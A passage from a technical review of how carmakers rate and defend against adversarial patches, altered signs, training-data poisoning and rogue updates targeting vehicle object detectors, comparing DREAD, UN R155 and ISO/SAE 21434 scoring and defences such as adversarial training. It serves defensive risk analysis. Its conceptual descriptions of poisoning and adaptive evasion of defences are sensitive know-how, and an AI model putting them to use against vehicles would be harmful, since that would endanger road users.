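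The same method can lead to different classes, as shown by a small experiment in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). In it, Dede, Hamon and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on German traffic signs and attacked it in two ways. In the first attack, small changes across the whole image made the detector report more than 100 signs where there were two. Dede and colleagues describe this as a loss of availability because it could slow the system down or make the car ignore the real signs.

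In the second attack, changing only a few pixels on a "keep right" sign made the detector report a "priority road" sign in the same place. The paper calls this "class spoofing" but describes the damage as a loss of integrity, which falls under tampering in STRIDE. The experiment is only an illustration. The paper shows one image for each attack and gives no success rates, and the sticker was simulated digitally.

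### Five scores for overlapping threats

STRIDE sorts threats but does not rank them. Wong Paz and colleagues rank theirs with DREAD, which rates five factors: potential damage, reproducibility (how reliably an attacker can repeat the attack), exploitability (how easy it is to carry out), the number of users affected, and discoverability (how easily someone could find the weakness). The score is the average of the five ratings, which run from 1 to 4 in this study. The table shows the entries closest to tampering with a detector.

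| Entry | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning tampering | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Tampering with the environment | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Camera image tampering | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Adversarial visual input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Decision AI model poisoning | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

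Adversarial visual input has the lowest damage value in the table but ties for the highest total score, because Wong Paz and colleagues consider it easy to find, carry out and repeat. Machine learning tampering gets more points for damage, but its total is seven points lower, with three of those points due to discoverability.

The average also gives damage only a fifth of the weight, so a rare attack that could kill someone would rank far below a common nuisance. An attack with the maximum damage of 4 and a 1 for everything else would score 1.6, while one with a damage of 1 and a 4 for everything else would score 3.4.

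A more serious problem is that the entries overlap. A printed patch on a stop sign fits "tampering with the environment", which includes printed images, and also "adversarial visual input", whose example is a stop sign that a detector mistakes for a speed-limit sign. Exploitability and affected users both get the lowest value in the first entry and the highest in the second, so the patch scores either 2.8 or 3.8. All 42 threats score between 2.4 and 3.8, so the patch ranks either near the bottom of the list or at the top, depending on which entry is chosen.

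"Machine learning tampering" is even harder to interpret. It is described as an attack that uses machine learning to alter data, so machine learning could be the attacker's tool or the target. If the entry is meant to include corrupted training data, it duplicates "decision AI model poisoning". One of these two entries has the lowest score in the study, and the other ties for the highest.

A carmaker that works through such a list from the top could treat an attack as urgent under one name and neglect it under another. The recommended defence is several sensors for the environment entry but a more robust model for adversarial visual input. Entries would overlap much less if they stated the point of attack, the access needed and the resulting error. For example, one entry could be "a person at the roadside hides a stop sign from the detector" and another "a person with write access to the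 training images plants a backdoor".

The study also has arithmetic errors. Overloading the lidar has the same five values as machine learning tampering, so it should score 2.4, not 2.5. A buffer overflow attack on the modem should score 3.2, not 2.6. The five scores in the table above are correct.

Scores from different studies are not comparable either. Yousseef and colleagues rate each DREAD factor from 1 to 3 and add the values, for totals from 5 to 15. They rate totals up to 7 as low risk and totals of 12 or more as high risk. In their analysis, altered software in a control unit with sensors scores 7 as spoofing and 9 as tampering, so the same change is a low risk in one class and a medium risk in the other.

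### One altered sign or a whole fleet

Dede and colleagues describe five hypothetical scenarios, three of which concern image recognition. They rate each scenario on impact, ease of detection, and cascade effect (how far the damage could spread), rather than giving it a single score.

| Scenario | Main assets | Impact | Ease of detection | Cascade effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or road markings | Recognition algorithms, sensors, vehicle functions | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
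| Poisoned stop-sign data | Decision-making algorithms, vehicle functions | High | Easy to difficult | Medium |
| Rogue model update | The carmaker's servers, software, the update system, keys and certificates, vehicle functions | High to crucial | Medium | High |

The altered sign has a low cascade rating because it can affect only the cars that pass it. If 10,000 cars pass the sign each day and 1% of them have a susceptible detector, it can mislead up to 100 cars a day until someone repairs it. Dede and colleagues expect the repair to take hours once the alteration is discovered. By contrast, if the carmaker has 500,000 cars on the road, a rogue update could reach all of them. Dede and colleagues give the example of an update that stops the cars from detecting pedestrians.

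The low rating is reasonable for one sign but doesn't account for copying. Anyone who has the file can print the pattern in another city, so the knowledge needed to make a local alteration can spread as widely as a software update.

In the poisoning scenario, the attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Automated cars stop and report the doubtful case to the carmaker, where an employee marks the sign as one to ignore. If this happens often enough, the whole fleet will drive past such signs after the next update, and the attacker can then change the lettering on real stop signs to "SHOP".

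The labels in this scenario are all correct, because a "SHOP" sign isn't a stop sign, so a check for wrong labels would find nothing. Dede and colleagues think that careful review of the reported cases could easily reveal the attack, but that the attack would be hard to detect once the model has learned the exception. They rate the cascade effect as medium even though the update reaches the entire fleet. They don't explain the rating, but a likely reason is that the attacker still has to alter a sign in front of each car.

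A fourth scenario confirms that the cascade rating depends mainly on access. The attacker breaks into the car's infotainment unit over the internet, reaches the internal network from there and makes small changes to the perception results sent to the planner. The planner gets false information, much as it would from an altered sign, but the cascade rating is high because the attacker can automate the break-in and repeat it on other cars.

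The other ratings are less useful. The ease of detecting altered signs is rated from easy to hard, which is the entire scale. A faint pattern is much harder to spot than a crude one, so the two should be separate scenarios. All the ratings are expert judgements, and Dede and colleagues had no record of real attacks to check them against.

In *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, from the French research project PRISSMA, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues instead start from the attacker, assessing each asset against seven kinds. One is a "roadside" attacker, who paints signs, adds objects or disturbs the light. This attacker can threaten the sensor data and the car's perception of its surroundings, so an altered sign clearly fits into the analysis whether it counts as spoofing or tampering.

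However, their table leaves the field blank for the combination of a roadside attacker and data collection from cars in use. The "SHOP" scenario describes such an attack, in which a person at the roadside corrupts the data that cars send back for training. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues also name integrity as the only security need of the vehicle's software, including its AI software. By that standard, copying a detector without changing it violates no security need, whereas Hoque and Hasan treat the architecture and weights as confidential.

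### The threat list in UN Regulation No. 155

In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, a carmaker must show that a new type of vehicle meets cybersecurity requirements to get it approved. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) covers vehicles in categories L, M, N and O, from motorcycles to lorries and trailers, if they have at least one electronic control unit. Annex 5 lists threats and the corresponding countermeasures.

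VicOne's *What is UN R155?*, a page by a vendor of vehicle security products, outlines the main groups of threats. Several kinds of tampering with a detector fit into them:

- Altering the weights before the carmaker signs an update belongs with update procedures, where one of the threats is the manipulation of software before the update process.
- An employee who misuses their access to the carmaker's servers to plant a manipulated model belongs with threats to back-end servers.
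- Forging the object list on the car's internal network belongs with communication channels, which include false messages.
- Disturbing the camera with pulsed light or a laser is closest to external connectivity, because that group includes attacks on sensors.

An altered sign is much harder to place. It could go with attacks on sensors, but the camera works normally and the attacker never connects to the car. "Spoofing" in the list refers to messages, so a poster made to look like a stop sign does not fit there. Poisoned training images could count as a server threat if the attacker breaks into the carmaker's data store, but not if the attacker puts up signs in the street and the cars collect the images. None of the groups deals specifically with the road scene or with what a model learns from its training data.

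The regulation still covers such attacks despite this gap. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. By these definitions, a patch is a threat and a detector's susceptibility to it is a vulnerability, whether or not Annex 5 mentions them.

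A workshop of the countries involved also concluded that Annex 5 should not become a checklist, and that the regulation's main impact comes from its requirements for a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A carmaker could therefore overlook altered signs if it only checks for the threats listed in Annex 5, but should find them if it starts from its own vehicle's assets.

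The amendments so far have not closed the gap. Supplement 1 clarified transition rules (GlobalAutoRegs). Supplement 2, in force since January 2024, improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023).

In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing the threat table to cover risks from vehicle operators. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) mentions false messages, injected code, manipulated vehicle data, denial of service and viruses, but not altered scenes or training data. A proposal from May, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), concerns which authority issues the certificates. The UN working party for automated vehicles has adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope as a draft of Supplement 4, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the final vote is not due until March 2027.

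### Faults, weak performance and deliberate attacks

A car can miss a stop sign without any attacker, and carmakers use different standards for different causes. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failing memory chip that corrupts the object list. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases where everything works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as when low sun washes out the sign. Yousseef and colleagues describe ISO 26262 as preventing system failures and ISO 21448 as ensuring that the vehicle performs safely in all circumstances.

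ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It would apply if the detector missed the sign because the training images contained too few snow-covered signs. If someone put a sticker on the sign to mislead the detector, ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, would apply instead.

Whether ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434 applies depends on intent, because the same technical weakness can fall under either. For example, a fence or a projected pattern can mislead the University of Florida's stereo cameras. The fence falls under ISO 21448, and the projected pattern falls under ISO/SAE 21434. Some cases are difficult to assign, such as when a teenager puts a band's sticker on a stop sign, altering it on purpose but not to deceive a car.

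Intent also changes the rating, because an attacker can deliberately create conditions that rarely occur by chance. If a detector fails only when a very unusual pattern appears on a sign, the weakness can be negligible under ISO 21448 but serious under ISO/SAE 21434.

Safety and security teams can easily both miss an attack. The safety engineers may leave out the sticker because it is deliberate, and the security engineers may miss it because they look for intruders in the car's networks. Pavlitska and colleagues avoid this gap by examining safety and security together. A carmaker with separate teams can also avoid it by deciding in advance which team is responsible for attacks in the street in front of the camera.

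## How high is the risk rated, and how much does attacker knowledge matter?

The carmaker's team responsible for altered signs and patches has to judge how urgent the problem is. In a TARA under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how much harm an attack could cause and how easily someone could carry it out, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The attacker's knowledge of the model affects only the rating for ease of attack, but it can move that rating from high to low.

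### The steps of a TARA

The engineers first define the item, which is the system under analysis, here a camera with its object detector. The table shows the steps that follow, based on the definitions in Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*. The example is a printed patch that hides a parked car from the detector.

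| Step | What the engineers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something worth protecting and the property it must keep | The object list, which must be correct (integrity) |
| Damage scenario | A harmful consequence for road users | The automated car hits the parked car and people are badly injured |
| Threat scenario | What could violate the property and lead to the damage | A pattern in the scene makes the detector miss the parked car |
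| Attack path | The attacker's actions, in order | Compute the patch, print it and stick it on the parked car |
| Impact rating | Negligible, moderate, major or severe | Severe |
| Feasibility rating | Very low, low, medium or high | Depends on the effort the attack path needs |
| Risk value | A number from 1 to 5 | Depends on both ratings |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Reduce the risk |

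Engineers rate the impact in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. If they retain a risk because of certain assumptions, they must record their reasons so that someone can check later whether the assumptions still hold.

Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, applies these steps to software that classifies objects in camera images. He lists seven assets, including the camera's view, the image on its way to the computer and the classification code. He rates physical injury as severe and property damage as major. He rates traffic violations, such as those caused by misclassifying an object at a four-way stop, as moderate financial damage. He describes his ratings as examples.

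The choice of damage scenario can affect the risk rating as much as anything the attacker does. A missed stop sign has a moderate impact if an engineer treats it only as a traffic violation, but a severe one if the engineer includes the collision that might follow. Ghosh's list of assets omits the training data. It also marks the integrity and availability of the classification code as worth protecting, but not its confidentiality, even though a white-box attacker needs a copy of the model.

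The standard gives an example of a risk matrix, which Marques and colleagues reproduce:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With high feasibility, the missed stop sign therefore has a risk value of 3 as a traffic violation and 5 as a severe collision.

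Different methods can also produce different risk values for the same attack. In an example from the standard, an attacker gets in over Bluetooth and switches off the headlamps at night, which could make the car hit a tree. The risk value is 4 in the standard, but Marques and colleagues got 3 when they rated the attack using entries from a public catalogue of attack patterns.

### Points for the attacker's effort

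ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe how to rate attack feasibility, but its Annex G gives three example methods. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show that two of them always give a very low rating to attacks that need physical access. One considers only how the attacker reaches the target, so it rates a network attack high whatever the attacker knows. The other uses a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws, and has no separate factor for knowledge of the item.

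These two methods are poorly suited to a roadside patch. An engineer who classifies the attack as physical, because the attacker has to go to the scene, must rate its feasibility as very low. With severe impact, the risk value is then only 2, even if anyone could download and print the pattern.

The third method measures attack potential, which is the effort an attack requires. Engineers give points for five factors and add them up. A higher total means more effort and therefore lower feasibility. Breier and Hou reproduce these example values:

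| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 1 month: 4; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

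A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. The window of opportunity describes how easily and for how long the attacker can access the target. Knowledge of the item means the information about the system that the attacker needs, such as the detector's weights. The more closely the carmaker guards that information, the more points this factor gets.

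The steps between levels are uneven. An attack that takes five weeks gets 13 more points for time than one that takes four, which is more than the difference in points between public and strictly confidential knowledge.

### One patch, four levels of secrecy

Suppose an expert (6 points) needs up to a month (4 points) to compute and test the patch for the parked car. Reaching the car is easy (1 point), and an ordinary computer and printer are enough (0 points). That makes 11 points before counting the attacker's knowledge of the model. These levels are illustrative and don't come from the standard or a published TARA. The risk values assume severe impact.

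| Knowledge the attack needs | Points for knowledge | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Restricted | 3 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Confidential | 7 | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Strictly confidential | 11 | 22 | Low | 3 |

For the same patch and car, keeping the model strictly confidential lowers the feasibility by two levels and the risk value from 5 to 3. The carmaker may still have to act in all four cases, because in Breier and Hou's experience companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. If the impact were only major, confidentiality would lower the risk value from 4 to 2, and the carmaker could use it as a reason to do nothing.

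The window of opportunity can change the rating almost as much. If the attacker wants to harm one particular person, they have to find out which road that person's car will take. With public knowledge of the model, a moderate window would raise the total to 14 (medium feasibility) and a difficult one to 20 (low feasibility). Breier and Hou cite criticism from the car industry that analysts interpret this factor very differently and that the whole method often gives inconsistent results.

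### What a surrogate model does to the rating

An attacker who uses a public detector as a surrogate needs only public knowledge, which gets 0 points. If the work still takes no more than a month, the total is 11 and the feasibility is high.

When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of using the highest feasibility rating among them. If the path that needs the secret weights is rated low and the path that uses a surrogate model is rated high, the threat scenario is rated high and its risk value is 5. Keeping the weights secret lowers the rating only if the surrogate path is also harder.

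Attacking a detector without access to its model is often harder, because attacks don't always transfer. In the tests on production cars, patches computed on surrogate models seldom hid signs, although posters that created false signs usually worked. None of the five feasibility factors covers the chance of success, but an engineer can allow for it indirectly by assuming that the attacker needs longer to find a patch that works. If this takes three months instead of one, time gets 17 points, the total rises to 24 and the feasibility is low. If the attacker also needs specialised equipment for testing, the total is 28 and the feasibility is very low.

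To justify a low rating, a carmaker therefore needs evidence of how long it takes to develop a working patch with public detectors, because keeping the weights secret is not enough. Testing the actual car against patches developed on several surrogate detectors would provide some of that evidence, although other patches could still work even if those fail.

Ghosh includes the AI model's robustness in the feasibility rating. This is sensible because a detector that resists most patches should get a better rating than one that fails easily. However, engineers must then decide which attacks to test, and a detector that resists old patches may fail against new ones.

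The rating can also change after the car goes on sale. Once someone publishes a working pattern, the difficult part is done, and another person might need only a day, a printer and no expertise, for a total of 1 point if the window of opportunity is easy. Breier and Hou show the same effect for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks software. On the same chip, the first attacker gets 27 points (very low feasibility), while someone who repeats the published attack on a unit they own gets 11 (high feasibility).

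They recommend rating hardware attacks for such a follower because cars can stay on the road for well over a decade. They also treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs protected information and can't extract it from another unit of the same type. By this standard, a carmaker could hardly claim many points for the secrecy of a detector that it sells in every car, though a robotaxi company would have a better case.

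Breier and Hou wrote these rules for attacks on chips and debug ports, and say that feasibility must be interpreted separately for attacks that deceive a sensor. For example, a published patch may stop working when the carmaker updates the detector. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value can't express an attacker's effort.

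### Less information, higher risk: an example from lane keeping

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications* (2026), ud din and Ahmed compare two attackers who differ mainly in what they know. Both target a simulated lane-keeping system that receives the car's position in the lane over the CAN bus. The attackers alter this value gradually, so that it still looks normal to the car's monitoring software. The controller then corrects an error that doesn't exist and steers the car out of its lane.

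One attacker has confidential design data, including the mathematical model of the car and the settings of the filter that estimates its position. The other has only recordings of normal CAN traffic and uses them to fit a statistical model that predicts the car's next position from its earlier positions, steering commands and rate of turn. This second attacker then sends the predicted position plus a small offset.

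Both attacks pushed the car about 1.25 metres off its intended path and kept it outside the lane for about 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds they lasted. None of the seven monitoring systems flagged more than 2.4% of the samples in either attack, compared with about 1% in normal driving. The two attacks were almost equally effective, but their feasibility ratings differ widely:

| Factor | With design data | With recordings only |
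|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |
| Risk value, severe impact | 3 | 5 |

Knowledge accounts for 7 of the 13 points between them. That difference alone would have lowered the total to 14, which is still medium feasibility. The rating rises to high only because ud din and Ahmed judge that the attacker with recordings also needs less time and expertise. This is debatable, because an attacker who already has the design data has less to work out.

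The severe impact rating is uncertain too. The simulated car weighs 380 kilograms and drives at 20 km/h in a lane 1.8 metres wide, much narrower than a normal traffic lane. Both attackers also already control the connection between the position sensor and the steering computer, which is a considerable advantage.

The recordings serve much the same purpose as a surrogate model, since both replace secret design data with something the attacker can get. But the recordings come from the system under attack, whereas a surrogate is a different network that may make different mistakes. The comparison supports the view that a risk rating based on secrecy can be wrong when an attacker can succeed without the secret data, but it doesn't show how often a patch will transfer.

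### Do the reasons support the ratings?

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine a TARA with the hazard analysis from ISO 26262, which rates how dangerous malfunctions are. They examine what each of five neural network weaknesses, including poor robustness, could cause by accident and how an attacker could exploit it. They rate feasibility and risk in words rather than by adding up points. The table shows three of the threats they link to poor robustness.

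| Threat | Feasibility | Reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | Needs physical proximity | High |
| A specially made object in the scene disturbs the sensor data | Medium | Physical access | High |
| Manipulated images poison the training data | High | Easy injection | High |

The sticker's impact is rated high because it could cause a crash. That is reasonable, since the impact rating assumes that the damage occurs. The tracker or a lidar might well prevent the crash, which makes the attack harder to carry out, but a crash would be just as harmful.

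Physical proximity is a weak reason to rate the sticker attack's feasibility as medium. In the points method, it would count towards the window of opportunity, which gets at most 10 points, while medium feasibility starts at 14. Proximity is also a small obstacle, because anyone can walk up to a parked car, and an attacker can put the sticker on their own car. A medium rating would be easier to defend if the attacker needed restricted or confidential knowledge of the detector, as in the worked example, but Pavlitska and colleagues don't mention knowledge in their reasoning.

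Whether poisoning is highly feasible depends on which data the attacker wants to corrupt. Suppose an expert can prepare the images within a month using ordinary equipment, which scores 10 points. If the carmaker uses a public collection to which anyone can contribute, the attacker needs only public knowledge and has an easy window of opportunity, so the total is 11, or high feasibility. If the images are in the carmaker's own data store, the attacker may need confidential knowledge and have a difficult window, which brings the total to 27, or very low feasibility. These scores are illustrative too, but they show that "easy injection" can't describe both cases.

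For the attack to work, images in the collection also have to pass the developers' selection and checks, and the carmaker has to train and release a detector with them. Pavlitska and colleagues name the model update and training pipeline as an asset, but leave it out of their analysis because they don't consider it directly affected by the weaknesses of neural networks. They therefore don't assess who could write to the training data, although the rating mainly depends on this.

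Wong Paz and colleagues rank the two kinds of attack in the opposite order, rating misleading visual input as easier to carry out than poisoning. Neither ranking is based on records of real attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues say that their ratings are subjective and that they had no incident data or expert panel to check them.

The sticker's high risk rating is therefore plausible, though not for the reason given. The rating for poisoning is convincing only for carmakers that train on data that outsiders can influence.

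### What the points leave out

Grosse and Alahi's broader study, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2024), reviews over 170 papers on attacks against AI in vehicles, including adversarial examples, backdoors and model copying, and assesses each kind of attack by exposure and severity. Pavlitska and colleagues note that this is not a complete threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Grosse and Alahi call for more realistic tests and more research on transfer and on attacks during training. A surrogate model's usefulness to an attacker depends largely on how well attacks transfer from it to the target, and better evidence on training attacks might settle the disagreement about poisoning.

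Feasibility points also don't show how good the evidence for an attack is. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels of concreteness for research on AI security, ranging from theory with no particular application to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. The patches tested on production cars would fall short of the top level because none of the studies documents a malicious use. A carmaker could record this level next to the feasibility rating so readers can tell a tested attack from a theoretical one.

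Stealth is also missing from the five factors. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California study, argues that even a highly successful attack may pose little everyday risk if it is conspicuous, expensive or hard to set up. The points for equipment and window of opportunity cover some of the cost and setup difficulty, but no points are added for the difficulty of hiding a large poster from passers-by. A policy brief on the same research, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, still calls physical attacks that need no access to the car's internal systems the most critical and practical threats.

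ud din and Ahmed propose a way to include detection in the risk value. Under the standard's example matrix, their hidden attack with recordings has a risk value of 5, but so does simply withholding the position value, which one of the monitors always notices. Their formula is

R = 1 + I × F × E,

where I is the impact, F the feasibility and E the share of altered samples that the best monitor misses. The hidden attack then scores 4.91 and the withheld value scores 1.00. The factor E is their own addition to a formula in the standard. It also assumes that noticing an attack prevents the harm, which is true only if the car or the driver can still react in time. For a roadside patch, E would have to reflect how soon someone notices the patch and removes it, and a car might pass before then.

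## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

To reduce the risk, a carmaker needs a defence for each point an attacker can reach. Cryptography can protect the image data, the stored model and the updates even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the keys stay secret. Defences against altered scenes are all much less dependable. The best ones preserve part of a detector's accuracy, and often much less when the attacker has prepared for them.

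### Protecting the data, the weights and the updates

To protect the camera link, the camera and the driving computer share a secret key. The camera uses the key to calculate a short code from each image and a running number, and sends the code with the image. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ. An attacker on the cable who changes even one pixel can't produce the matching code without the key. The computer detects repeated images by their running number and delayed ones by a time limit. The calculation needs dedicated hardware to keep up with the camera's data rate.

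Secure boot protects the stored software. When the computer starts, a small program in unalterable memory checks the digital signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on. If the carmaker also signs the weights and the confidence threshold, changing even one bit of them makes the check fail. To catch changes in memory after startup, the computer can repeat the check on the weights while the car is driving.

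The car should also refuse to install any version older than the one it has, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old, correctly signed detector with a known weakness. A carmaker that wants to go back to an earlier detector must then sign it again under a new version number. To catch weights altered before signing, a second team should test the finished file on images that the first team can't access.

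To protect training data, a carmaker can restrict who may change images and labels, log every change and have people check random samples. If an attacker has altered 1,000 of 100,000 images, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker has altered only 100, the chance falls to 26%. Even if the sample includes an altered image, the checker may take a missing box for an ordinary mistake.

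In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe industry practice against attacks such as false CAN messages as relatively mature, and contrast it with the newer weaknesses of vision-based systems. Of the 237 publications they review, 115 deal mainly with defences, but only 33 of those are specific to autonomous systems.

None of these measures stops a crafted object in the scene. A patch on a parked car, like the sticker on a stop sign, appears in a genuine image with a valid code. The detector's weights are correctly signed and its training data was clean, but it still misses the car because of what it learned from that data.

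### Testing a defence with an adaptive attack

Defences against altered scenes either change the detector or add a step before or after it. To find out whether such a defence works, researchers need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

In the earlier notation, an ordinary attacker maximises J(f(x + d)), where f is the detector. If the carmaker adds a filter g in front of the detector, an adaptive attacker maximises J(f(g(x + d))) instead. The toy detector's logit has to fall by more than 2.94 to hide the object. Suppose one pattern lowers it by 5 without the filter but only 1 with it, and another lowers it by 3.5 without the filter and 3.2 with it. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter chooses the first pattern and fails, while one who does chooses the second and succeeds.

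Testing a filter only on patches that predate it is weak evidence of how it will perform against future attacks. The people who designed those patches had no reason to evade the filter, while its developers could study the patches. Surviving an adaptive attack is better evidence but not proof, because a more skilled attacker might still find a pattern that works.

### Training the detector on attacks

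In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector while it learns. They look for weights θ that

minimise E[max L(f(x + d), y)], with the maximum taken over all d in S.

Here L is the detector's error, y is the correct list of objects, and E is the average over the training images. For each image, the program finds a change d that makes the error large, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. It repeats this throughout training, so the detector is trained on attacks designed for its current weights.

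Developers must choose the set of changes S before training, and the detector may remain weak against changes outside it. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that such training usually depends on a particular attack objective, a limit on the change and a way of measuring the error, so the protection may not carry over well to new attacks or other detectors.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of change to the training images to try to cover a wider range of attacks. It places patches at random positions on about half the objects, divides each patch into 64 parts and keeps the 32 where a change affects the error most. It also adds faint noise of at most 4/255 to the whole image.

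Training with plain square patches alone did not help. When Li and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN this way, its average precision for people under a patch attack was 35.4%, slightly worse than the 37.3% of an undefended detector. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive parts of the patch raised it to 77.6%. Without an attack, the fully trained detector scored 95.4% on INRIA Person, a collection of photos of people, compared with 96.2% for the undefended one.

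Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards. The finished detector has the same structure as before, so the method adds no computing time in the car. The benefit depends on the detector. It was small for FCOS, a one-stage design, whose average precision under a patch attack was 58.0% with this training and 53.9% with ordinary training. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO detectors, because the method needs a network that has already had adversarial training on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO.

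### Finding the patch and covering it

A masking defence covers suspected patches in the image before it reaches the detector, and leaves the detector itself unchanged. It looks for patches either by measuring properties such as fine detail or by using a second network trained on known patches, then fills the suspicious area with black or a plausible background. This can fail if the search misses the patch or selects something harmless. If the patch covers most of a pedestrian, even a perfect mask leaves little of the pedestrian for the detector to recognise.

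Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such defences and two certified ones in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. The images came from INRIA Person and COCO, a collection of everyday photos. Against patches meant to hide people, the undefended detectors had a mean average precision of 30.7% for people. The table shows results for four of the masking defences against an attacker who knew each detector's weights but did not adapt the patches to the defence.

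| Defence | Average precision under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1% | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 459 ms |
| SAC | 60.9% | 44 ms |

On the hardware in this test, even SAC is too slow to process every frame at 30 frames per second. PAD is far too slow to use in a moving car, since a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds PAD takes.

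The results also depend heavily on which patches the developers used in training. With SAC, average precision was 4.2% against AdvCloak, a patch absent from SAC's training data. It rose to 71.3% after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, which didn't contain AdvCloak either. With another defence, Adyolo, the same retraining raised average precision only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Patches that look like ordinary pictures were another weak point. SAC made practically no difference against one of these, although that patch was less harmful to begin with.

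The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches, photographing 30 kinds at distances of 3 to 9 metres. Several other defences did better than PAD, which covered the patches but also tended to misclassify people as patches and cover them too. In a car, such a defence could remove pedestrians from the car's images without the attacker having to fool the detector.

### What remains when the attacker knows the defence?

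In adaptive tests, Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass, while PAD stayed largely effective. They attribute PAD's resistance to a large, complex model that makes the attack hard to calculate. A better method of calculation could remove this advantage.

Li and colleagues tested masking defences and adversarial training on the same detector, Faster R-CNN, against adaptive attacks. The table gives the average precision for detecting people. AdvOD is an earlier form of adversarial training that uses only faint noise. The clothing test used computer-generated images of a person in an outfit completely covered in a computed pattern.

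| Defence | No attack | Adaptive patch | Adaptive clothing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| SAC | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% |

SAC failed the clothing test completely, with a result no better than having no defence. PBCAT kept about two thirds of the accuracy it had on the same kind of image without an attack, which was 92.5%. (The paper's text calls SAC the best of the defences without adversarial training against the patch, but the table shows that Jedi did better.)

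A test with older attacks can lead a carmaker to expect too much protection from a defence. On Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard reached 85.8% in Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, which used older attacks, but 47.0% in Li and colleagues' adaptive test. The two teams used different patches and images, so the adaptation may not account for the whole difference.

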